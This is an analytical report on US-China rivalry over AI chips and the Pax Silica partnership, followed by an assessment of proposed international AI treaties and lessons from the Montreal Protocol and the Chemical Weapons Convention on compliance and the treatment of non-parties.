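This time, the Chinese government threatened to retaliate. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it broke the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset the Chinese government more than almost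 anything, except perhaps Taiwan.

The two announcements are the closest to a controlled comparison in this sequence, because the same two governments were preparing for the same summit both times. China criticized the partnership declaration in general terms but responded to the export rule with a threat. However, the declaration had not yet harmed China, so the comparison cannot show how China would react to a partnership with binding duties.

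The rule also departed from the tiers the declaration had just created. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore and, with some exceptions, to the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status. All three countries had signed the declaration the day before. The new licence requirements also apply to Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which are founding members of WAICO. The Commerce Department says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or a lower export-control status, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

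### Why China held back in November

China did not carry out its threat in the following week. It had earlier suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers, and on 24 November it extended the suspension, which was about to expire. Letting the suspension expire would have been an easy way to retaliate because it would have required no new announcement. At about the same time, a Chinese airline agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

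The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* gives several reasons for the restraint. Xi wanted stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and he was due to meet Trump again in December. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said China had many options and was being patient while the Americans decided what they wanted. Its response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. Foreign data centres had 90 days to get licences, so in November nobody could have measured the harm.

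The extension lasts only until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that it did not end China's general licensing system or its ban on sales to the US military. On 25 November, the United States announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on China. The Chinese government could therefore still retaliate when the truce expires in January.

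A truce doesn't reliably prevent retaliation. The two countries also had a truce in September 2025, when the affiliates rule led China to impose its widest mineral controls so far. Those controls worked, and the United States suspended the rule within weeks. The Chinese government may have held back in November 2026 because it had more to lose, or because it had already shown it could retaliate and felt less need to do so again.

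### Which moves did China answer?

Placed on the escalation ladder, the Chinese responses look like this:

| China's response | What it followed | Rung | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's encirclement speech, March 2023 | US chip controls | Protest | Chip controls and wider rivalry |
| Gallium and germanium licences, July 2023 | Dutch rules on chipmaking machines | Economic retaliation | Partners' export controls |
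| Graphite licences, October 2023 | Wider US chip controls | Economic retaliation | Export controls |
| Minerals ban, December 2024 | Wider US chip controls | Economic retaliation | Export controls |
| Rare-earth licences, April 2025 | US tariffs | Economic retaliation | Tariffs |
| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Affiliates rule | Economic retaliation | Export controls, though probably drafted earlier |
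| Ban on dual-use exports to Japan's military, January 2026 | Pax Silica launch; dispute over Taiwan | Economic retaliation | Taiwan |
| WAICO signing, July 2026 | Second Pax Silica summit | Counter-coalition | A plan from July 2025 |
| Package of countermeasures, August 2026 | US bans on Chinese equipment | Economic retaliation | The equipment bans |
| Criticism of "bloc confrontation", August 2026 | Draft exclusivity letter | Protest | The letter |
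| Criticism of "small circles", 16 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Protest | The declaration, in familiar phrases |
| Threat of countermeasures, 17 November 2026 | US rule on remote access to chips | Protest | Export controls |

Two of these could be mistaken for reactions to Pax Silica. One is China's ban, on 6 January 2026, on exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to Japanese military users. It came less than a month after Japan signed the founding declaration, but the two governments had been quarrelling since November over the Japanese prime minister's suggestion that Japan might use force if China attacked Taiwan.

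The August measures came six weeks after the June summit. According to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), China tightened export controls on drones, penalised six American organisations and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers. The commerce ministry called its response "overall restrained" and blamed US Federal Communications Commission restrictions on Chinese telecoms companies, drones, routers and undersea cables, along with recent import curbs on robots and power inverters. A week before the measures, when the commission banned imported humanoid robots, Mao Ning had promised to defend Chinese companies (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2026*).

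Timing alone would be a weak test because Pax Silica makes news so often. It gained members or published a text in December, January, February, June and November. The 30 days after each event add up to 150 days, or about 41% of the year, so a Chinese measure announced on a random day would often fall within 30 days of one. Each measure's stated reason and target are more informative. Judged by these, no economic measure in the table was a response to a partnership declaration, while four followed export controls.

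One of those four was a response to partners, though. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 came out of private talks with the United States, and China responded when the two countries put what they had agreed into law. This suggests that the San Francisco Declaration's working groups could provoke retaliation if members write the groups' results into export rules, even though the declaration itself drew only a familiar complaint.

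China has not retaliated against Pax Silica, but that is also limited reassurance because the partnership has existed only during the truce. China may have disliked the partnership enough to act but held back to protect its tariff relief. If it retaliates in January, it will have several grievances and need not say which one mattered most, so the role of Pax Silica may be unclear.

Faster development, the next rung, is harder to judge. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's remark after the Shenzhen meeting that, because China was building its own supply, Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips the United States let them buy under licence. Turning down better chips is a sacrifice that signals distrust, but it also helps Chinese chipmakers, whom the government has subsidised for more than a decade.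 Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) puts the monthly capacity of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, at 1.12 million wafers in September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. That growth of about 10%, compared with about 18% during 2024, shows no acceleration since Pax Silica began. However, most of the capacity is for ordinary chips, and a secret AI programme would not show up in it.

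### Isolation, exclusive blocs or a common rivalry

When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said it did not mean to isolate any country. The members' behaviour since then mostly supports this. Australia, Singapore and Kazakhstan all kept working with China on AI, and no published declaration forbids it. The main evidence against the department's claim is the exclusivity rule in the draft letter, since a government that wanted an open group would have no use for one. Even if nobody set out to isolate China, it will lose leverage and income if the members succeed in buying fewer Chinese minerals.

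China accuses the United States of forming closed and exclusive blocs. This is inaccurate as a description of the declarations, but it would describe the letter well. The accusation also seems inconsistent with China's own conduct. In its October 2025 controls, China claimed authority over companies in third countries, which the Chinese foreign ministry calls "long-arm jurisdiction" when the United States does it.

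A third view is that rivalry between the two countries drives both groups, so neither group caused the other. The Standard compares them to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but doubts that they can become closed blocs, partly because China is the dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals. The dates support this view, since Xi's speech, the chip controls and the plan for WAICO all came before Pax Silica. Each side also took its main measures in response to something other than the rival group.

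Domestic politics also played a part in the chip rule. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said a scandal at Nvidia had driven it. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls, had resigned days before the rule appeared and was back in his job by 24 November, with Trump's help. Chen Hong, a professor at East China Normal University, said in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* that domestic pressure and struggles between departments were shaping American policy. Doshi and Chen agree on little else, but if they are right, the rule came out the day after the San Francisco Declaration largely by chance. A Chinese official who saw the two announcements as a single plan would have misread the timing, though both did increase the pressure on China.

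## How would a binding AI treaty treat states outside it?

No group of states has yet tried a binding treaty that limits frontier AI and acts against outsiders. The drafts and essays that propose one differ most over which states should form its core, and therefore which would be outside it. If the United States and China form the core, the outsiders that matter most are Russia and the smaller nuclear powers. If the United States leads its allies without China, China is the main outsider, and the treaty exists largely to keep its members ahead. If middle powers begin alone, the outsiders include the United States and China, which do most of the frontier work.

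### A joint American and Chinese core

MIRI, the Berkeley research institute, set out a treaty of the first kind in November 2025. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has fifteen articles. They aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. (The US government's term "super intelligence" covers far less capable systems.)

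The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and at first the only ones. Both must agree before the council acts, and either can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty from day to day. The council can also amend the treaty by itself. Other parties may suggest amendments but have no vote on them, so a government could find its duties changed without its consent. This makes two tiers inside the treaty and one outside:

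| | United States and China | Other parties | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Banned | Banned | Presumed to be an attempt at superintelligence |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Needs the same approval | Reserved for parties |
| Buying AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
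| Buying chipmaking machines | Council must agree | Council must agree | Presumption of denial |
| Changing the rules | Both must agree | May make suggestions | No say |

The upper training limit is about a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. In the middle band, inspectors from both countries must approve a run in writing at the site, and either can refuse. Developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. For models that already exist, the ban on further training starts lower, at 10^23 operations. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and nobody can withdraw the ones whose developers released them openly.

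To keep anyone from training in secret, parties would have 120 days to move any set of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared, monitored sites. The figure of 16 fits the training limits. Sixteen H100s, working at half their full speed on 8-bit numbers, do

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16

operations a second. They would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with an undeclared set could therefore get into the monitored band, but would need a lot of patience to break the ban.

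Under supervision, parties could keep running existing models, and companies would keep ownership of their data centres. Specialised systems for medicine or driverless cars could be permitted to exceed the general limit. The treaty is stricter about chipmaking machines because a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

### What outsiders would lose

Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Under Article VI, parties would also need authorisation to sell an outsider any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That technology is about fifteen years old and is used in cars and household electronics, so an outsider's supply of ordinary chips would depend on a body that the United States and China control.

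The draft treaty lets outsiders rent monitored chips in party states over the internet, although its commentary says parties could ban this. It encourages but does not require parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries. Parties may not fund, teach, host or equip prohibited research anywhere. In a post on states that stay outside, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that researchers who move to a non-party country to continue such work should know they risk arrest.

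Some states outside the treaty would not be treated as adversaries. The treaty would need to cover Taiwan's chip factories, for example, but Taiwan's disputed status makes ordinary membership difficult. Under the draft's proposal, Taiwan would declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections, much as it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the NPT.

The harshest clause is Article XII, on "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that any state, party or not, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to, a party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the state's chips or destroy its hardware by military force. Except in an emergency, the party must first try milder measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not take territory or try to change the other state's government. It must state publicly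 what would end the action, and stop when that condition is met. The other parties promise not to treat such an action as aggression.

Under Article II, any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A non-party that trained another model the size of DeepSeek's V3 could therefore be attacked, whatever it wanted the model for. The attacking party doesn't need the council's permission, because the council reviews the action only afterwards. A state that withdraws from the treaty must give up its AI hardware and remains subject to the same article.

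MIRI's researchers argue that a treaty covering most of the world is not enough, because one uncontrolled superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They wrote the threat of force into their treaty text, where most treaties leave it implicit, because they think a clear threat deters better and because a written clause can limit the use of force.

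### A cartel or a shared sacrifice?

States outside the treaty could see it as coercion by a cartel. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). Two states with about 90% of the hardware would be telling all the others to stop, and would decide between themselves when the ban ended.

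The draft partly addresses this by holding the United States and China to the same training limits as everyone else, whereas the NPT lets its upper tier keep the weapons it forbids to others. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the United States would be giving up its lead. Most states have no frontier project to give up, so they would lose little, and they would gain chips and an advisory role.

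Even with a shared training limit, the United States and China would keep some privileges. A company in France or India that wanted to train a mid-sized model would have to show inspectors its code and data. The inspectors may not carry data away, but the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, so the company's two strongest foreign competitors would learn a lot about its methods. A government with no wish to build superintelligence might refuse to join for that reason alone, and the treaty would then put it in the same category as a government that wanted to build it.

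*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. Its 15-seat council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states from different regions. Most decisions need a majority, so neither superpower has a veto. This gives Russia, Britain and France a reason to join that they lack in the two-member version. Non-parties would fare no better than in that version, because Article I denies them chips in almost the same words. The United States and China, whose consent matters most, might hesitate to join a treaty that lets other members outvote them.

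A training ban does not have to include measures against outsiders. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the same limit of 10^24 operations in a treaty open to every state. Parties would report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council, and the treaty provides for no chip embargo or sabotage. It would alarm outsiders much less, but they would be free to continue, since any permanent member could block action in the Security Council. MIRI's clauses reflect this trade-off. The more certain the core wants to be that nobody outside builds superintelligence, the more it has to threaten states that never agreed to stop.

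The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects incentives to persuade most states to join. Parties could use the coalition's computing clusters, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. For states that stay out, the team cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with states that seek dangerous technology. These examples are awkward because North Korea built its bomb despite sanctions, as MIRI acknowledges in its draft's commentary, and attacks on Iran's inspected sites have led its politicians to debate leaving the NPT.

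MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. An appendix to its draft describes one possible path, which begins with the United States and China promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Secure lines of communication follow, along with yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems. Negotiations on the actual limits come only in the third stage. The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resemble the early stages, which impose nothing on other states. An outsider that foresaw the limits would have years to stockpile chips or bargain for a place on the council.

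### An American-led core without China

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a very different core in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use its lead to become militarily superior, and would share the benefits of AI with states that supported it. As more states joined, the remaining adversaries would be isolated, and eventually they would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei called this an "entente" strategy, the same word used for the coalition that Bethmann feared in 1914.

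In *Chips for Peace*, published the same year, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe suggested a milder arrangement. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, and working together, mainly through chip controls, to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Both proposals borrow from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. In O'Keefe's version, members restrict themselves before they restrict anyone else, and military superiority is not the goal.

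The physicist Max Tegmark answered Amodei the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that researchers are closer to building AI that surpasses people than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of the race may lose everything along with everyone else. If the West adopts the entente strategy, he expects China to respond with its own and both sides to cut corners on safety. He proposes that the United States and China each impose binding safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest. The two could then press the rest of the world to follow, which would lead back to a joint core.

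His objection is weaker against *Chips for Peace*, because members that regulate themselves have agreed to go more slowly. But they would keep denying chips to China, which would still have a reason to hurry with its own.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examined a US government project based on the ideas of Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. To succeed, the United States would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, keep control of its own systems and then turn better AI into a decisive advantage. They rate the risks of war, loss of control and a lasting bad regime as high, and only the risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists as low. For an internationally agreed halt, they rate the risks of war and loss of control as low. Both work at MIRI and favour the halt, so their ratings are better evidence of what they think the plan requires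 than of how likely it is to fail.

Someone who thinks AI will remain controllable can reasonably prefer the American-led core, since democracies would then set the terms. But the plan depends on how the excluded state behaves. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, a coalition formed to win the race could provoke China into joining it, though a coalition that held back would give up its lead if China is in fact set on racing.

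Amodei now puts more weight on the speed of development. According to the news agency ANI, he calls for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Companies can take that step without a treaty. Coordination on pace is harder to limit to American companies, because if the American lead is as short as MIRI estimated, they could slow down for only a few months before they needed China to slow down too.

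### Middle powers on their own

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of about thirty researchers and former officials, want what they call "bridge powers" to build frontier AI together. The term covers mid-sized economies with real AI talent and industry, such as the European states, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. Today these states can either rely on American or Chinese systems, whose suppliers may cut them off, or avoid those systems and fall behind. They experienced a mild form of such a cutoff in June 2026, when two Anthropic models were suspended.

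The case for pooling rests on the cost of training. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so a group of countries can share the expense. The blueprint projects that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Talent is less of an obstacle than money, since 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

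By the blueprint's figures, however, the G7 countries other than the United States together had about 7% of its AI computing power in October 2025, and about a third of China's. The partnership would therefore bet on new methods and on reliability, which banks or hospitals may value more than raw ability. It hopes to stay close to the frontier, and perhaps pass it, without matching American spending.

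This plan calls for building AI and sets no limits on it, so by itself it would add a third competitor to the race. Its connection to a treaty is indirect. Abecassis and colleagues think the bridge powers would have something to bargain with when the rules are negotiated if they had their own models.

Middle powers have large markets, which they could open only to companies that show restraint. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that parties to its proposed treaty ban imports of AI services developed outside the treaty. The proposal is meant for a coalition that includes both superpowers, but the European Union, Japan and a few others could apply a similar rule alone, for example by admitting only models trained within agreed limits. American and Chinese companies would then have a reason to comply even if their governments never signed a treaty. But the importers need these models.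 If a developer chose to leave the market, European companies would lose the best models while their American competitors kept them. The threat would be more believable if the importers had a good model of their own.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some writers think rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage through AI. It would disable the rival's project first, by covert sabotage or, if that failed, by open attack. Since each side knows this, neither should try for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

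Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas a state threatening an AI project would have to act first, against a project that had harmed nobody and whose progress it could only estimate. Barnett and Scher point out that the projects would have to be secure against terrorists and thieves, yet open enough for rival governments to observe and disrupt them. They rate the arrangement's risk of war as high.

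Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a government might not attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks would work. And China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so bombing data centres to stop what looks like a harmless activity would be an enormous gamble. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whom they cite, titled their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But Rendall and colleagues also recall that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

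Much depends on how bad the government thinks a rival's success would be. Let q be the chance that the project would succeed, L the loss if it did, s the chance that an attack would stop it, and C the expected cost of attacking. An attack is worth making when

s × q × L > C, or q > C / (s × L).

Suppose that an attack works half the time and that nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000. If attacking a nuclear-armed state carries a 5% risk of such a war, C is 50. For a target without nuclear weapons, let C be 1. (All these numbers are invented.) The government should attack if it puts the chance of success above these levels:

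| Target | Rival's success would cost 100 | Rival's success would cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons (C = 1) | 2% | 0.2% |
| Nuclear weapons (C = 50) | Never | 10% |

The first column describes a government that fears losing influence, and the second describes one that fears extinction. MIRI's draft belongs in the second column because a note to the draft compares an outsider's superintelligence with a mass thermonuclear exchange. A government in the first column would find it useful to threaten a weak state with sabotage, but it would not sabotage a nuclear power, and a nuclear-armed rival that knew this would ignore the threat. The most dangerous case may be a government that moves from the first column to the second during a crisis, after its rival has got used to ignoring its threats.

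Article XII of MIRI's draft relies on the same kind of threat, but it specifies in advance which activity would bring an attack and what would end it. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on each government to judge for itself when a rival has gone too far. A written rule gives the target more assurance that restraint will keep it safe, but only if the target believes the parties will follow the rule.

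### What an excluded nuclear power might do

Open war is the least likely response to any of the three cores. Benson and Smith's model of a slowly forming alliance helps explain why. In the earlier example, a rival attacked if the allies had more than about a 28% chance of completing their pact in any one period. If the coalition wanted decisive superiority, the rival would have nothing to gain from a later war, and that change alone lowers the threshold to 11%. But both figures depend on the assumption that war now would win the rival half of what is in dispute. Against a nuclear-armed coalition it might win only a tenth, in which case attacking is never worthwhile, however fast the coalition moves. Poor prospects in war do little to discourage the rival from espionage, sabotage or faster development.

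Under the joint core, Russia is the power most likely to be excluded. It has few advanced chips and would have no other major supplier once China joined, so it could not race for long. It would probably protest, smuggle what it could, welcome researchers who wanted to leave party states, and demand a seat on the council as a condition of joining. Its nuclear weapons would make an attack under Article XII very risky, so the United States and China would have to rely on denying it chips. That depends on both keeping to the embargo, and either might make an exception for a useful partner, as China did when it sold reactors to Pakistan and the United States did when it tolerated Israel's nuclear weapons.

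Britain and France could also be outside the council. They are more likely to join and complain than to stay out, since they depend on American chips and protection. India would be harder to predict, because it might object to this treaty's ranking of states as it did to the NPT's.

An American-led core would leave out China, which is far better equipped to respond. China has its own chip industry and a growing nuclear arsenal, and it would probably restrict mineral exports again if its truce with the United States lapsed. Uncertainty about its rivals' intentions has so far given China a reason to be patient, and a binding treaty designed to keep it permanently behind would remove that uncertainty. China would then have a strong incentive to speed up its AI development, steal what it could not develop, and offer its partners a rival treaty.

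Amodei's entente strategy assumes that China would eventually accept the coalition's offer. China might, if the coalition's lead became overwhelming and the offer were believable. But a coalition with an overwhelming lead could also withdraw the offer, and China would have to give up its own programme before learning whether the coalition would keep its word. The period just before the lead became decisive would be the most dangerous. Rendall and colleagues worry in particular about Taiwan, where a race over AI could push an existing dispute into war.

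A middle-power core would frighten the excluded nuclear powers least, because it could not threaten their security for many years. The United States and China would more likely treat it as a nuisance or as something to win over. Either could offer individual members better terms to leave, and the United States could also withhold the chips the partnership would need at first. If the partnership approached the frontier, its data centres would attract spies from both countries, and its members would have to decide whether to share what they had built with an ally that was trying to stay ahead of them.

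## Which treaty features help compliance without alarming outsiders?

Whichever states form the core of an AI treaty, its members will keep to it only if cheating doesn't pay. A government that weighs costs against benefits complies when

d × L ≥ G,

where d is the chance that the others detect cheating, L is what the government loses if they do, and G is what it gains by cheating. With a gain of 6 and a loss of 10, detection must reach 0.6. If cheating also forfeits treaty benefits worth 5, the loss rises to 15 and a detection chance of 0.4 is enough.

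A lower rank can change every term:

| Situation of the state | Gain | Loss | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full benefits, as above | 6 | 15 | 0.40 |
| Its tier gets benefits worth only 2 | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| It wants the banned capability more because the upper tier has it | 9 | 15 | 0.60 |
| It is weak, so the upper tier can punish it harder | 6 | 20 | 0.30 |

Inspectors may also check the lower tier more often, as they do under the NPT, which raises the actual chance of detection. But if the other parties punish only half the cheats they catch, the expected loss from being caught falls from 15 to 7.5, and the chance of detection has to reach 0.8 to offset a gain of 6. A very powerful state may face so little punishment that inspection can't deter it. If it would lose only 5, even certain detection would not outweigh the same gain.

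This condition doesn't include an outside rival because the rival has promised nothing. But most ways of raising d or L also affect the rival, so a feature that improves compliance among the parties can still push it to escalate.

### Why high compliance can mislead

Governments comply with most of their treaties, although penalties are rare. In the early 1990s, the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes and others concluded that enforcement matters little. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and proposed to reduce them through advice, funding and transparency.

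Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied that governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They imagined a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes than before when rehearsals are cut, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She misses that the orchestras may be playing easier pieces.

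One definition of a treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In one model of a trade treaty, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to keep both countries to a 5% cut. Even a threat to end the treaty for good cannot keep them to a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation as the cuts get deeper.

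By this standard, the US-Soviet arms treaty SALT II was shallow, because it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Later treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles were much deeper but had no formal penalties, which is hard for the theory to explain. Downs and colleagues suspect these treaties look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that would have kept building the missiles was disappearing.

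Agreements on oil pollution from tankers show how the choice of rule affects enforcement. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged three to thirty times the limit. A new agreement in 1978 required separate ballast tanks instead. Almost all owners installed them, although the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. An inspector can find a missing tank in port far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, and detention in port cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule therefore raised both the chance of detection (d) and the violator's loss if caught (L). A limit on AI chips has a similar advantage over a limit on training runs, since inspectors can count chips.

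### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could wait ten years before making the same cuts as richer ones. From 1990, the parties tightened the treaty from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out and set up a fund to pay for the phase-out.

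| | Richer parties | Developing parties | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC use | Halve by 1999; later, end by 1996 | Same cuts ten years later; later, end by 2010 | No limit |
| Money | Pay into the fund | Receive the agreed extra cost of switching | None |
| CFC trade with parties | Allowed | Allowed | Parties stop buying from 1990 and selling from 1993 |

The lower tier here was temporary and had lighter obligations, while the lower tier in the NPT is permanent and has heavier ones. Both tiers had to reach the same end point, so developing countries did not have to accept a permanently inferior status.

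The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund had a budget of $160 million for 1991–93, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In later agreements with large producers such as China, the fund paid in instalments that depended on verified cuts in ozone-depleting substances, so a government that cheated would lose the remaining payments.

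Under an unusual exception to the trade limits, a non-party could keep trading if it reported its data and the parties judged that it was following the rules. An outsider therefore knew how to end the restriction and could do so without signing anything. South Korea, a growing exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992, and accounts of the treaty often give the trade limits as a reason. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

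Scholars disagree about how much the treaty itself achieved. Downs and colleagues cite two studies that found it added little to what governments would have done anyway, and note that most of the cuts came before ratification. But this evidence concerns the early, weaker treaty. The parties added the fund and the ban on sales to outsiders when they moved from halving CFC use to ending it, which fits the claim that deeper treaties need stronger incentives. In 1995, Russia admitted that it would miss its deadline. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and offered help, and Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000 with foreign money.

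Air measurements can reveal illegal CFC production without inspectors. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, although governments had declared almost no production. They used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Even here, the cheating lasted for years, and a secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the air.

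The Montreal Protocol offers little evidence about how to reassure a military rival, because CFCs gave nobody a strategic advantage, substitutes turned out to be affordable, and the United States and the Soviet Union were both parties from the start.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to all its parties. Each must destroy any chemical weapons it has and may not make more. The treaty's organisation in The Hague inspects the weapons sites and the chemical industry.

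This equality came late in the negotiations. The United States had wanted to keep 2% of its chemical weapons until every state capable of making them joined the treaty, which would have created something like the NPT's upper tier. In May 1991, President George H. W. Bush dropped that demand and agreed to give up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the treaty took effect. Negotiators finished the text the next year. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023.

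Non-parties face trade limits that depend on how dangerous a chemical is:

| Chemicals | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve agents and others with little peaceful use | Banned |
| Schedule 2: precursors with some industrial use | Banned since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Exports allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade with non-members put pressure even on the United States, because most of its trading partners were joining. Its chemical manufacturers warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The limits had less effect on governments that saw chemical weapons as a matter of security. North Korea and Egypt never signed, and Israel signed but did not ratify.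 Egypt ties its position to Israel's nuclear weapons, which limits on chemical trade cannot affect.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, when the US threatened air strikes and Russia, Syria's ally, pressed it to join. The treaty organisation's investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons again. In 2021, the parties suspended Syria's vote, a trivial loss for a government fighting for survival.

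A treaty can also treat parties unequally even when its rules are formally the same for all. Any party may demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another party's territory, and the target may not refuse, though it may cover equipment or limit which rooms the inspectors see. Yet the US law that implements the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. No party requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. About 40 exporting states also coordinate their chemical controls separately through the Australia Group, whose rules can restrict sales even to states that have joined the treaty. Iran and others have long complained that this discriminates between parties.

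### Why trade limits may fail against a near-equal rival

Limits on trade with outsiders work best when almost every other state has joined the treaty. Suppose a state would gain 4 by avoiding the treaty's restrictions, and trade with the whole world is worth 10 to it. If the parties make up a share m of the world market and cut off outsiders, the state loses 10m by staying out. It joins once m is above 0.4, and each new party increases the loss for states still outside.

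If a rival with 35% of the market stays outside and cuts off anyone who joins, joining costs the state another 3.5 in lost trade, so it joins only if 10m is above 7.5. The parties can never control more than 65% of the market, so 10m is at most 6.5 and the state stays out. It would have joined without the rival's counter-ban.

China could impose such a counter-ban on minerals, as its export licences have shown. It also has the means to replace what it loses. If it replaces a fifth of the remaining loss each year, an annual loss from exclusion of 10 in the first year falls to about 5 in the fourth. Small states joined the Montreal Protocol instead of building their own chemical industries, but a large state may build its own industry and end up less dependent than before.

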